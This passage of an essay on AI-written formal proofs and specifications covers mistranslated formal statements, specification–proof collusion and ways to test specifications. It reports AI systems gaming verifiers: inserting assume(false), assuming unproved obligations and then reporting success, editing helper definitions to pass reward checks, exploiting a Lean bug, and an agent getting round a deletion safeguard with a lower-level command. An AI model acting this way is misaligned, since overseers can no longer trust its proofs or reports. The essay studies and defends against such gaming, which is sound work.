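- Nothing required anyone to run the check on Verus's translation, although the agents had been running it.
- A change to the code that prints the verdict could make a checker print "verified" for a proof it had rejected.

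One of the AI attackers wrote the change that caused the last leak before the guardrails stopped it, and reported that it had created nothing.

After Philipp's fixes, the system stopped every defect on the list. But the fixes were written for that list, so this is limited evidence that the system would stop other defects. The first fix for the printing code, for example, missed two variants that a reviewer then tried. The protections also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still change a frozen file with a short Python script, then update the record meant to reveal the change. Moving the protections to a separate account or machine would be a more convincing fix than blocking another command.

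### What remains trusted

Philipp's manifest still includes Isabelle's kernel and code generator, several compilers, the specifications, and the parts of Verus that turn Rust into its last intermediate language. It also includes Verus's standard library, where a separate run certified 95.9% of the proof steps and left 87 to Z3. The parsers are a weak spot because no human read them. Philipp tested one by introducing 18 deliberate errors. The agents' tests missed 15, including one that made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to", but new tests catch all 18 errors. Having two checkers helps less than it might, because the agents all ran models from the same family and could share a misunderstanding.

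The version of Verus that Philipp used has three known soundness bugs in these trusted parts. Each lets someone prove a false statement without skipping any proof. Certificates can't detect these bugs, because the formula Verus sends is unsatisfiable and Z3 correctly reports that it is. Philipp's checkers avoid the affected features, and the Isabelle checkers provide a separate check that doesn't involve Verus. Someone who uses Verus on an ordinary program has no such separate check, even if every solver answer comes with a certificate.

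Some bad programs would pass even if every tool worked perfectly. Like con-leche's theorem, the specification for the SAT checker only rules out wrong acceptances. A checker that secretly rejects certain valid certificates, or sends a copy of its input to others, still meets that specification. Philipp built neither, but concludes that only a person reviewing the specification could rule them out, for example by also requiring the checker to accept every valid certificate.

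## How often does the formal statement differ from the claim it is meant to express?

Even a very short specification can be wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts the definition because a false statement can be well formed. But no proof of the statement would pass the kernel, so anyone who tried to write one would probably find the mistake quickly.

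A mistake that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2026), Karazoupis wrote a Lean version for even numbers n from 6 upwards that required (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. These conditions are the same in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every n. All six kernel checks in Comparator Live, an online tool from the Lean project, correctly accepted the proof, since the formal statement is true. When Karazoupis checked the pair against 999,998 even numbers using exact arithmetic, 3 + 3 equalled n only for n = 6.

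Karazoupis made this mistake on purpose, but people and AI systems also make it by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports several cases in two published collections of test problems for AI provers.

### Which errors does a proof attempt expose?

The answer depends mostly on what the error does to the statement. The table adds examples from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, from *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), and from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of formal statements that Google DeepMind and outside mathematicians run.

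| Error | Example | Effect | Does a proof attempt expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | Fermat's equation with zeros allowed | The statement is false | Usually |
| Missing hypothesis | "A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum", with the empty set allowed | The statement is false | Usually |
| Library convention | Goldbach's conjecture with subtraction that stops at zero | The statement is trivial | Only if someone asks why the proof was so easy |
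| Contradictory hypotheses | A sequence with smallest period N, where no number below N may be a period, not even 0 | Nothing meets the hypotheses, so any conclusion follows | Only if someone asks why the proof was so easy |
| Wrong definition | Dividing a group into parts that generate it, instead of parts that cover it | The statement is about a different problem | Often not |
| Missing conclusion | An inequality without the question of when both sides are equal | The statement is too weak | No |

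The same kind of error can have different effects. In an example Ammanamanchi and colleagues take from a linear algebra textbook, the Lean version omits the hypothesis that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The theorem holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, although they write that it needs the hypothesis. The Lean version is therefore stronger than the textbook exercise, and a proof of it would also settle the original.

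Trying to disprove a false statement is often the quickest way to discover that it is false. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and the maintainers report that the results mostly reveal errors in the statements.

An AI system can reveal that a formal statement is trivial by solving a famous problem too easily. This seems to have happened when Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to solve Problem 124 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* describes a milder error, an unintended extra hypothesis that the proof didn't use. Both accounts could be right if the statement was also too easy for another reason.

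Sometimes no formal statement can be faithful to the original wording, because the wording is ambiguous. Erdős's Problem 728 is one such case. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that the AI proof settles a strengthened version of the problem that seems to capture what Erdős meant.

A successful proof is also evidence that the formal statement is right. The company Axiom Math recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on many definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a proof rules out every error that would have made the statement false. The statement is also unlikely to be trivial, since an AI system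 would probably have found a short proof if it were. But a definition could still be wrong in a way that leaves the theorem true and about as hard to prove.

### How common are these errors?

The simplest mismatch is Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 cases of this among the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 collection, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so these aren't translation errors, but readers who see a Lean file next to a paper may wrongly assume that it proves the result in the title. The count doesn't include statements that look right but contain a subtle mistake. Buzzard has no reason to expect many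 of those, but says that nobody has checked systematically.

The benchmark miniF2F, which researchers have used for years to compare AI provers, contains 488 competition problems whose formal statements are supposed to match the English ones. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions by hand, found discrepancies in more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were impossible to prove as written, so a successful proof would not have revealed most of the errors. Many formal versions were easier than the original, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. The standard was strict, since a formal version could count as a mismatch if it included an answer that contestants had to find themselves.

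These errors had a large effect on reported progress. According to published results, AI translators got 97% of the miniF2F problems right and AI provers solved 69% of them. If both numbers were reliable, and a good translation were as easy to prove as the benchmark's own version, the two systems together should solve about 67%. When people compared the final theorems with the original problems, they found that the systems had solved only about 36%.

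*Formal Conjectures* has fewer errors, probably because experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. An audit of 100 of its statements found 14 that didn't match their sources. Four of these were unprovable, three were too weak, and seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard to prove. Trying to prove the statements could expose the four unprovable ones and perhaps two of the weak ones, which may have trivial proofs, but probably not the other eight. The maintainers treat 14% as a lower bound. The rate for research problems may be higher, since 43 of the 100 statements were simple tests and basic facts about definitions.

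The maintainers have also classified the 291 errors they have fixed in the whole collection, which now has 7,559 statements. In 252 cases the source was clear and correct, and the mistake was made in translation. The most common translation mistakes were misrepresenting the source, for example with the wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis (140 cases), and overlooking how Lean treats numbers or other objects (103). The other 39 errors came from unstated conventions or errors in the source. In a smaller test, the AI prover described in *h1* (2026) proved eight targets from the collection, two of them only after the statement was corrected.

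Errors seem to be rarer when a statement uses only simple concepts. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. An AI agent based on Google's Gemini translated them into Lean. Another Google system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled 44, and people who reviewed all 44 found no mistranslations. Mistranslated conjectures are probably easier to settle, so they should be overrepresented among the solved ones, which makes this result more encouraging. But the sample is small, and Adamczewski expects at least some of the other translations to be wrong.

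### Are AI translators getting better?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without having to prove them. An agent running GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and a panel of three human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. An expert also found three errors in a sample of 70 translations that the judges had accepted. Together, these results suggest that about 30% of the well-formed translations were wrong.

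Letting the agent see Lean's error messages and revise its work greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones. An agent that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it may end up with a different theorem.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four of them, less than 1% of the 454 translations the two models attempted. The true rate may be higher because GPT-5.2 may have missed some errors. The closer review also relied on AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models being tested, though the same procedure's verdicts on earlier translations had agreed well with those of human reviewers.

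AI judges are less reliable when a translator gets many attempts. Ospanov and colleagues tested a translator called Herald on half of the original miniF2F problems. With one attempt per problem, an AI judge approved 49.6% of the translations and human reviewers approved 55.3%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge approved a translation for 97.5% of the problems, but the reviewers agreed for only 62.7%. This is probably because a translator with enough attempts will eventually produce something the judge wrongly accepts.

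Error rates are hard to compare between studies because researchers disagree about what counts as the same statement. *Fyan* (2026) reports a recheck of 300 translations from an existing benchmark, which had labelled 150 of them faithful. Under a stricter rule, which allowed a difference only if a reader could see at a glance that it didn't change the meaning, 56 of those 150 were judged unfaithful.

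There is much less evidence from outside mathematics. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) includes a human review of 25 formalised rules about traffic and wildlife, four of which didn't fully capture the original. The sample is too small to show whether such rules are harder to translate than theorems.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A formal statement can be right even if the formal proof doesn't follow the written argument published with it. This distinction is central to a dispute about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions in three dimensions can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that the company's AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that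 formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page paper by the end of September.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct. They distinguish two tasks that people call "autoformalisation". The first is formalising a proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, where any valid Lean proof counts as a success. The second is translating a text faithfully, which is much harder because every definition, lemma and argument has to keep its meaning.

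In one example, GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean's check therefore confirms the theorem but not the written proof, which is still wrong.

This kind of silent repair also happens in practice. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 19% of incorrect steps (22 of 117), where students most needed the system to find a mistake. In 12 cases, the system corrected a small error that stopped Lean from accepting the step, although its instructions were to preserve what the student meant.

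Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's paper and Lean code disagree. One is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the first m derivatives of a function φ in terms of the derivatives of another function F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The other is a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains an extra quantity, and its proof replaces a textbook theorem cited in the paper with a similar fact that is easier to establish.

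Lean therefore doesn't confirm either result as the paper states it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, which seems right. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatches are poor evidence that it is. Its argument for m + 4 derivatives, for example, is short and looks correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also accept that Lean has established the main theorem, and the mismatches don't cast doubt on it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the formal statement was already in its collection and that OpenAI changed only details such as imports and notation, so OpenAI didn't write the statement to suit its proof. An older statement can still contain an error, as the audit of 100 statements shows, but there is no sign of one here. The official problem has four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Readers need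 to know this because many people who hear that the Navier–Stokes problem has been solved will think of the version without an outside force.

*ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) cites the paper by Bastounis and colleagues when discussing why people still have to examine formal statements. But examining OpenAI's main statement would not have revealed these mismatches, which are in the lemmas and proofs behind it. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatches, but anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work has to check the paper's proof or use the weaker Lean version.

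### Can any program translate every text faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on faithful translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solutions in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. No program can decide whether there is one for every polynomial, even with access to a hypothetical device that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop.

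Lean can accept a translation even if r doesn't exist. Its library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the equation holds. The translation would then have a meaning that the original lacks.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the usual method of guessing a translation and checking it in Lean is "doomed to mistranslate". This goes further than their theorem, which applies to a translator that must give a definite, correct answer for every text. A practical translator could say that it doesn't know, or write the assumption into the statement by beginning it with "if such an n exists". Human translators presumably face the same limit. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often real textbooks contain definitions like this.

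Their account of a project by Meta is more relevant to current practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community soon disputed this. Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy looked through the translations and found none without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had succeeded on an algebraic geometry book only where the results were already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

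## What can go wrong when the same AI writes the specification and the proof?

An author who has to prove a theorem as well as translate it into Lean can benefit from a mistranslation, unlike one who only translates it, because a weaker statement is usually easier to prove. If one AI system writes the specification, the program and the proof, and its work counts as finished once the checker accepts it, weakening the specification may be the quickest way to finish.

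### A sorting program that returns nothing

Let P be the program, S the specification, and I the intention, meaning what people want the program to do. The checker confirms that P satisfies S. People want to know whether P satisfies I, and for that they need a second fact:

If P satisfies S, and S implies I, then P satisfies I.

"S implies I" means that every program that satisfies S also does what people want. The checker can't confirm this, because nobody has written I in a formal language.

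An author who is free to choose S can always find one that P satisfies. The simplest is a vacuous specification such as "true", which every program satisfies. At the other extreme, S can require exactly the output that P returns for each input. Almost no other program satisfies such a specification, so it would pass a test for vacuity, but it makes every bug in P a requirement. An AI system that infers specifications partly from existing code, as Cadar and Roychoudhury propose, could drift towards this second kind without any bad intent.

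If the sorting specification loses its rearrangement half, a program that always returns the empty list can be proved correct. The proof takes one line, while insertion sort needed four lemmas. Most reviewers would notice that a two-line specification had lost a line. They might not notice the problem with this one:

- The output is in non-decreasing order.
- The output is as long as the input.
- Every number in the output occurs in the input.

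A function that repeats the first number satisfies all three clauses, turning [3, 1, 2] into [3, 3, 3]. Each clause is true of a real sorting program, so a reviewer who only asks whether the clauses are correct will approve them. The reviewer also has to ask which wrong programs the clauses allow.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes AI-generated specifications for array programs that left out the length of the result, so a program that returned an empty array passed.

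### Three routes to the same file

Specification-proof collusion is a specification and a proof that fit each other but not the intention. The name suggests a plot, but there doesn't have to be one. Suppose the specification of a login program requires it to admit everyone who enters the right password, and doesn't require it to turn anyone else away. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

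- The AI tried to prove the missing requirement, failed, and dropped it in order to pass.
- The AI misunderstood the task, and wrote the program, the specification and the proof on the basis of the same misunderstanding.
- The AI left the requirement out deliberately, so that the program could also admit anyone who enters a secret phrase.

In all three cases, the specification could read the same and the proof would be valid. Philipp, whose verified checkers were written entirely by AI agents, acknowledges that the project's data can't distinguish honest errors from gaming. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Having a separate writer produce the specification removes the prover's incentive to weaken it, but doesn't help if the new writer has the same misunderstanding. Random tests may expose an accidental gap, but are unlikely to find a secret phrase.

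There is plenty of evidence for the first two routes and very little for the third.

### Models that game the verifier

*AlphaVerus* reports the earliest of these experiments. Its system used Llama 3.1 70B to translate verified programs from Dafny into Verus, with successful translations serving as examples for later rounds. Aggarwal and colleagues turned off the filters that normally remove bad translations and ran the system on 100 programs. One translation soon contained "assume(false)", a debugging command that makes Verus assume a contradiction, after which any program passes. Within a few rounds, the model was using it in all its programs. When the researchers blocked the command, the model switched to trivial specifications and rarer debugging commands.

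Nobody had retrained the model. It copied whatever the verifier had accepted before, so this behaviour requires neither reinforcement learning nor any understanding of what the trick does.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (Di, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar shortcut in a generated proof for a function that should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The proof ends by assuming the required result. The paper calls such added assumptions a common pattern of cheating.

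Commercial coding agents have done it too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an earlier project in which AI agents wrote cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier. An agent that couldn't prove some of its proof obligations told the verifier to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the assume command but excluded code from verification in many places instead. Philipp couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as network connection handling, has to stay outside the verifier. The remaining protections were the written rule and human review.

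An audit of a specialised Lean prover gives a better idea of how much such shortcuts can distort results. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, using a search method that allowed 128 attempts per problem. The model seemed to solve 44. Vamshi and Yang then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, and rejected 19 of the 44 because they depended on the axiom for unfinished proofs. A search for the word "sorry" could miss the unfinished step because of a Lean bug that the model's developers had reported in 2025. With plain repeated sampling instead of the search method, the audit rejected 8 of 18 proofs, a similar share. It rejected none from two other provers, so the problem seems specific to this model.

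The benchmark supplied the statements in that study, so the model could cheat only in the proofs. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a case closer to a weakened specification. They were training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each Lean proof that passed their checks. Around step 80, its pass rate suddenly shot up. The checks confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem still read the same, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including helper definitions, and had learned to cheat that way. The researchers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

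| | Passed the old checks | Also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Model that had learned to cheat | 999 | 286 |
| Model retrained with the stricter check | 702 | 499 |

The model that cheated looked much better under the old checks but produced far fewer acceptable proofs. The old checks therefore overstated its ability, and training with them had made it worse at the task.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed their training to prevent this. The model receives a fixed specification and writes only the program and the proof. An audit extracts the specification from each submission, compares it with the original, and looks for added assumptions. The scores make cheating unprofitable:

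| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Required facts assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

They also count the required proof steps in advance, so a model can't raise its score by giving itself less to prove. After training, a 35-billion-parameter model wrote verified programs for 93.5% of unseen problems in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, up from 66.1%. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real bug reports in Python projects, its score rose from 56.3% to 100%. So a model can improve a lot without controlling the specification. The results don't show how much cheating the audit prevented, because the main comparison run, which rewarded only complete proofs, also counted only programs with sound proofs.

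These cases mostly don't conflict with the December 2026 remark by Breitner, who had seen no agents attack Lean unasked, "only publicity stunts" that made them look sneaky. "Assume(false)" is a documented feature of Verus, and the editable definitions were a gap in the researchers' own checks. DeepSeek's prover is a partial exception because it benefited from a Lean bug without being told to. But that bug only affected what Lean reported to the user. The kernel had not accepted a proof of a false statement without assumptions, and the list of axioms revealed the problem.

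Breitner's observation is therefore reassuring about kernels, but it is little evidence about whether models will take easier shortcuts. A model that can pass by adding an assumption does not need to search for a kernel bug. The sequence in *AlphaVerus* suggests that blocking one shortcut makes the next more likely. A weak specification is harder to block than a forbidden command because no list of forbidden words will catch it.

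### Weak specifications without an obvious motive

Trivial specifications seem to be a small part of the problem. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a small model trained with reinforcement learning to write Dafny programs together with their specifications. Of 115 failures the paper analyses, 60 had specifications that were too weak, 51 had specifications that Dafny couldn't verify, and only 4 had trivial ones. A filter for trivial specifications would have missed most of the cases in which the specification allowed too much.

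*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an audit of about 2,000 specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for its bug reports. Half of the specifications failed at least one of five requirements, and 95% of those that failed were unfaithful, meaning they did not capture what the bug report called for. Even among specifications that met the other four requirements, which include soundness and completeness, 36% were unfaithful. Ma and colleagues achieved 100% on the same benchmark when specifications were supplied, so deciding what to prove was harder there than proving it. Newer models may do better, as they do on textbook theorems, but bug reports usually leave out much more than theorems do.

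A statement can look mathematical and still miss the whole point of a problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines 314 statements that an AI system both wrote and proved. About 74% passed an automatic test for being true and non-trivial, but a manual audit suggests that only about 43% expressed the original problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but has nothing to do with why 129 is the answer. The audit covered only 45 examples and had a single reviewer, so the 43% is a rough estimate.

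In a large project, empty statements can go unnoticed for a while. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq into Lean in six weeks. The first audit of the whole project found 1,091 statements that the translation had reduced to "True". Such placeholders may be an innocent way to start a large translation, but "True" can be proved however badly the compiler works. The audit also found that the build, which appeared to compile everything, compiled only one file and none of the translated modules. The team repaired both problems before relying on any later checks.

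Philipp's SPARK project has the clearest examples of misunderstandings that verification didn't catch. In one, the agent made a mistake in how SSH derives its encryption keys. The protocol hashes several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, and so did the initial handshake, which doesn't use the derived keys. The error appeared only when the program couldn't exchange the first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the program against a copy of itself would have missed the error, because both copies would have made the same swap.

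In the other example, a routine for a newer encryption scheme always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs passed, and so did the tests using official data for the smallest version, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The agents had proved only that these two programs would not crash or read outside their memory, not that they computed the right results. A specification of what they should compute might have revealed the errors. But if the same agent had written that specification from its misreading of the standard, the program would have matched it and the proof would have passed. Philipp gives the same warning about tests: an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build one wrong assumption into both.

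People also write faulty specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass. An AI can introduce such bugs faster and in greater numbers, and it sometimes has an incentive to do so.

There is much less evidence of deliberate sabotage. Philipp's argument that a specification can leave room for a backdoor is convincing, but it describes a possibility, not something an agent did. The behaviour of Philipp's agents was mixed. When a safeguard stopped one of them from deleting a leftover branch of the code, it tried a lower-level command that the safeguard didn't cover, although it was only cleaning up. An agent in the same project discovered that one of its own tests was comparing no files at all, and reported this without being asked. These incidents don't show that current models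 plan backdoors, and a successful proof can't rule it out because the proof would succeed either way.

### How much a successful proof tells us

How much we should learn from a successful proof depends on how often bad programs pass too. Suppose that a program is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone checks it, where "good" means that it satisfies the intention. If the AI chooses the specification, perhaps 95% of good programs pass and 90% of bad ones do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a program which passed is good is

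(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The proof has raised our confidence from 50% to 51%, even if the checker works perfectly.

Now suppose that somebody else has written and frozen the specification, so that the AI can't adjust it. Passing becomes harder, and only 80% of good programs pass, but only 2% of bad ones do:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98.

The second test rejects more good programs but is still far more informative, because the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio of the pass rate for good programs to the pass rate for bad ones. That ratio is about 1.06 for the first test and 40 for the second. The difference is just as important if we start out more sceptical. If only one program in ten is good, passing the first test raises the probability that a program is good to about 10.5%, and passing the second raises it to about 82%.

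These pass rates are invented, but the figures from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* are close to the first case. If we count a proof as good when it passes all the checks, 28% of the cheating model's attempts were good (286 of 1,024), compared with 29% of those that passed the old checks (286 of 999), so the researchers learned almost nothing from a pass. For the retrained model, 49% of all attempts were good, compared with 71% of those that passed the old checks.

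A check's error rate depends on who or what wrote the proof. The old checks accepted 97% of the cheating model's bad proofs but only 39% of the retrained model's. An error rate measured on honest authors or an earlier model may be far too low for a model that has trained against the check.

The 2% in the example also has to include gaps in the frozen specification, and it applies to a single attempt. Repeated attempts help a bad author, as they do when false proofs are tried against several checkers. Within 50 independent attempts, a bad author would succeed about 64% of the time, and a good author almost certainly would. Starting from even odds, we can then be only about 61% confident in a program that eventually passes. People who receive a proof should therefore ask how many attempts came before it.

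### Would a second model help?

One remedy is to have a different AI model write the specification. This removes the most direct incentive to weaken it, since the second model doesn't have to write the proof. It can also expose misunderstandings. Suppose each model misreads a certain requirement 10% of the time. If one model writes everything, the mistake goes unnoticed 10% of the time. If two models split the work and only one misreads the requirement, the program and the specification will usually disagree, and the proof will fail. The mistake goes unnoticed only if both models make it, which happens at most 1% of the time if their errors are independent.

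But the errors may overlap, as with proof checkers. Knight and Leveson found overlapping errors among student programmers, and AI models often have more in common than those students did, such as much of their training data.

The sources that discuss this problem for formal specifications mostly warn about it without measuring it. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical textbooks into Lean, notes that AI reviewers "can share correlated failure modes". In Philipp's project, nearly all the agents ran the same model. Shared errors do limited harm to the proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them, but the specifications and reviews have no such protection. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair. The agents were also not fully separated, since the ones that wrote the second checker read the specifications written for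 the first.

Zhang and colleagues report a case in which AI judges and most human reviewers missed the same error. In one of their audits, AI judges agreed that 46 translated theorems were faithful, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed 44 of them. A later check in Lean showed that one of the 44 was wrong. The Lean version added an assumption that wasn't in the textbook, that an infinite series converges absolutely, which roughly means that the order of its terms doesn't affect the sum. One case isn't enough to measure how strongly errors are correlated, but it shows that even adding people to a panel of models doesn't guarantee an independent check.

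A different model may be a better or worse critic. Vamshi and Yang tested several models as critics to rate the intermediate proof steps that another model proposed. Replacing the original critic with DeepSeek's prover raised the share of problems solved from 84.2% to 86.1%, while replacing it with Kimina lowered the share to 82.7%. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how many problems the system solved, not how many mistakes the critic caught.

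A more basic limitation is that the second model may omit a requirement. The program still satisfies the weaker specification, so the proof passes. If the two models instead interpret a requirement differently, the proof will probably fail, which alerts somebody. The failures in *Re:Form* suggest that specifications are often too weak, so omissions could be the more common problem. A second model also offers little protection against a deliberate gap if it has the same aim as the first, as two copies of one model might.

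A second model is probably still worth using, especially if it comes from another developer and works from the original requirements without seeing the program. *M2F* used people rather than AI reviewers for the final check. Before freezing the theorem statements that the system would have to prove, they compared every one with the textbook and found nothing to correct.

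## How can a specification be tested without trusting its author?

People can test a specification much as they test a program, because it is precise enough for a computer to run it on examples, alter it, and prove theorems about it. The tester doesn't need to know whether the author made an honest mistake or left a gap on purpose, though a dishonest author can get around some tests more easily than others.

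### Can anything meet the conditions?

The easiest test is to look for an input that meets the specification's preconditions. If there is none, every program satisfies the specification. An SMT solver can do the search, and anyone can check the values it finds.

One such input isn't much evidence, though. A function that searches a list by repeatedly halving it needs the list to be in order. Suppose the author requires the number at position i to be at most the number at position j, for all i and j, but omits "whenever i comes before j". Only lists whose numbers are all equal meet this condition. The solver might return [5, 5, 5], and the test would pass. Asking for a list with two different numbers would expose the mistake.

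Another quick test is to check whether the specification's description of the output mentions the input. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of about 300 lines that reads Dafny specifications without running the verifier and raises a serious warning if the postconditions, which describe the output, never refer to the input. "The output is ordered" fails this test, but the weakened sorting specification that also requires the output to be as long as the input would pass, because it mentions the input.

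The tool's warnings led to the discovery of five bugs in three verified projects. In a Dafny version of Amazon's encryption library, the specification allowed an encryption function that returns a single zero byte for every message. The actual code appeared to be correct, but the proof guaranteed much less than readers might assume.

### Examples to accept and examples to reject

A specification should accept correct behaviour and reject incorrect behaviour, and specific examples can test whether it does. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) divides these examples into four kinds and illustrates them with a function that returns the first position of a number in an ordered list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

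| The specification must | Example | Mistake that this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept valid inputs | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Requiring every number to be larger than the one before |
| Reject invalid inputs | [3, 2, 3] | Forgetting to require an ordered list |
| Accept correct outputs | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Allowing only positions in the list |
| Reject incorrect outputs | 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Allowing any position of 20, not just the first |

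A proof attempt is least likely to expose the mistakes in the first and fourth rows, because a precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose makes the program easier to verify.

Some specifications can't run as ordinary code because they make claims about infinitely many values. A tester can instead use a verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts a correct example. If the attempt fails, the specification may be wrong, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. Goldweber and colleagues recommend then trying to prove that the specification rejects the example. If that proof succeeds, the specification is wrong.

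They found three bugs this way in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. In one, the model of a dishonest computer left out an attack it should have allowed. When they corrected the model, the protocol's safety proof failed, and they constructed a case in which safety failed too. A second error had made the specification too loose elsewhere, and the two errors had largely cancelled each other out.

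Examples test only the cases someone thought to try, so property-based testing generates many more inputs automatically. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, report that this method exposed overly loose specifications in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code. Testers can also keep every counterexample they find. In Philipp's project, reviewing agents search for behaviour that a specification wrongly accepts, and each instance they find becomes a permanent test case that the specification must reject.

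### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks whether the verifier can still prove that each changed program, called a mutant, meets the specification. If it can, the mutant survives, and the specification may be too loose.

Insertion sort puts each number just before the first element that is at least as large. Here are six mutants:

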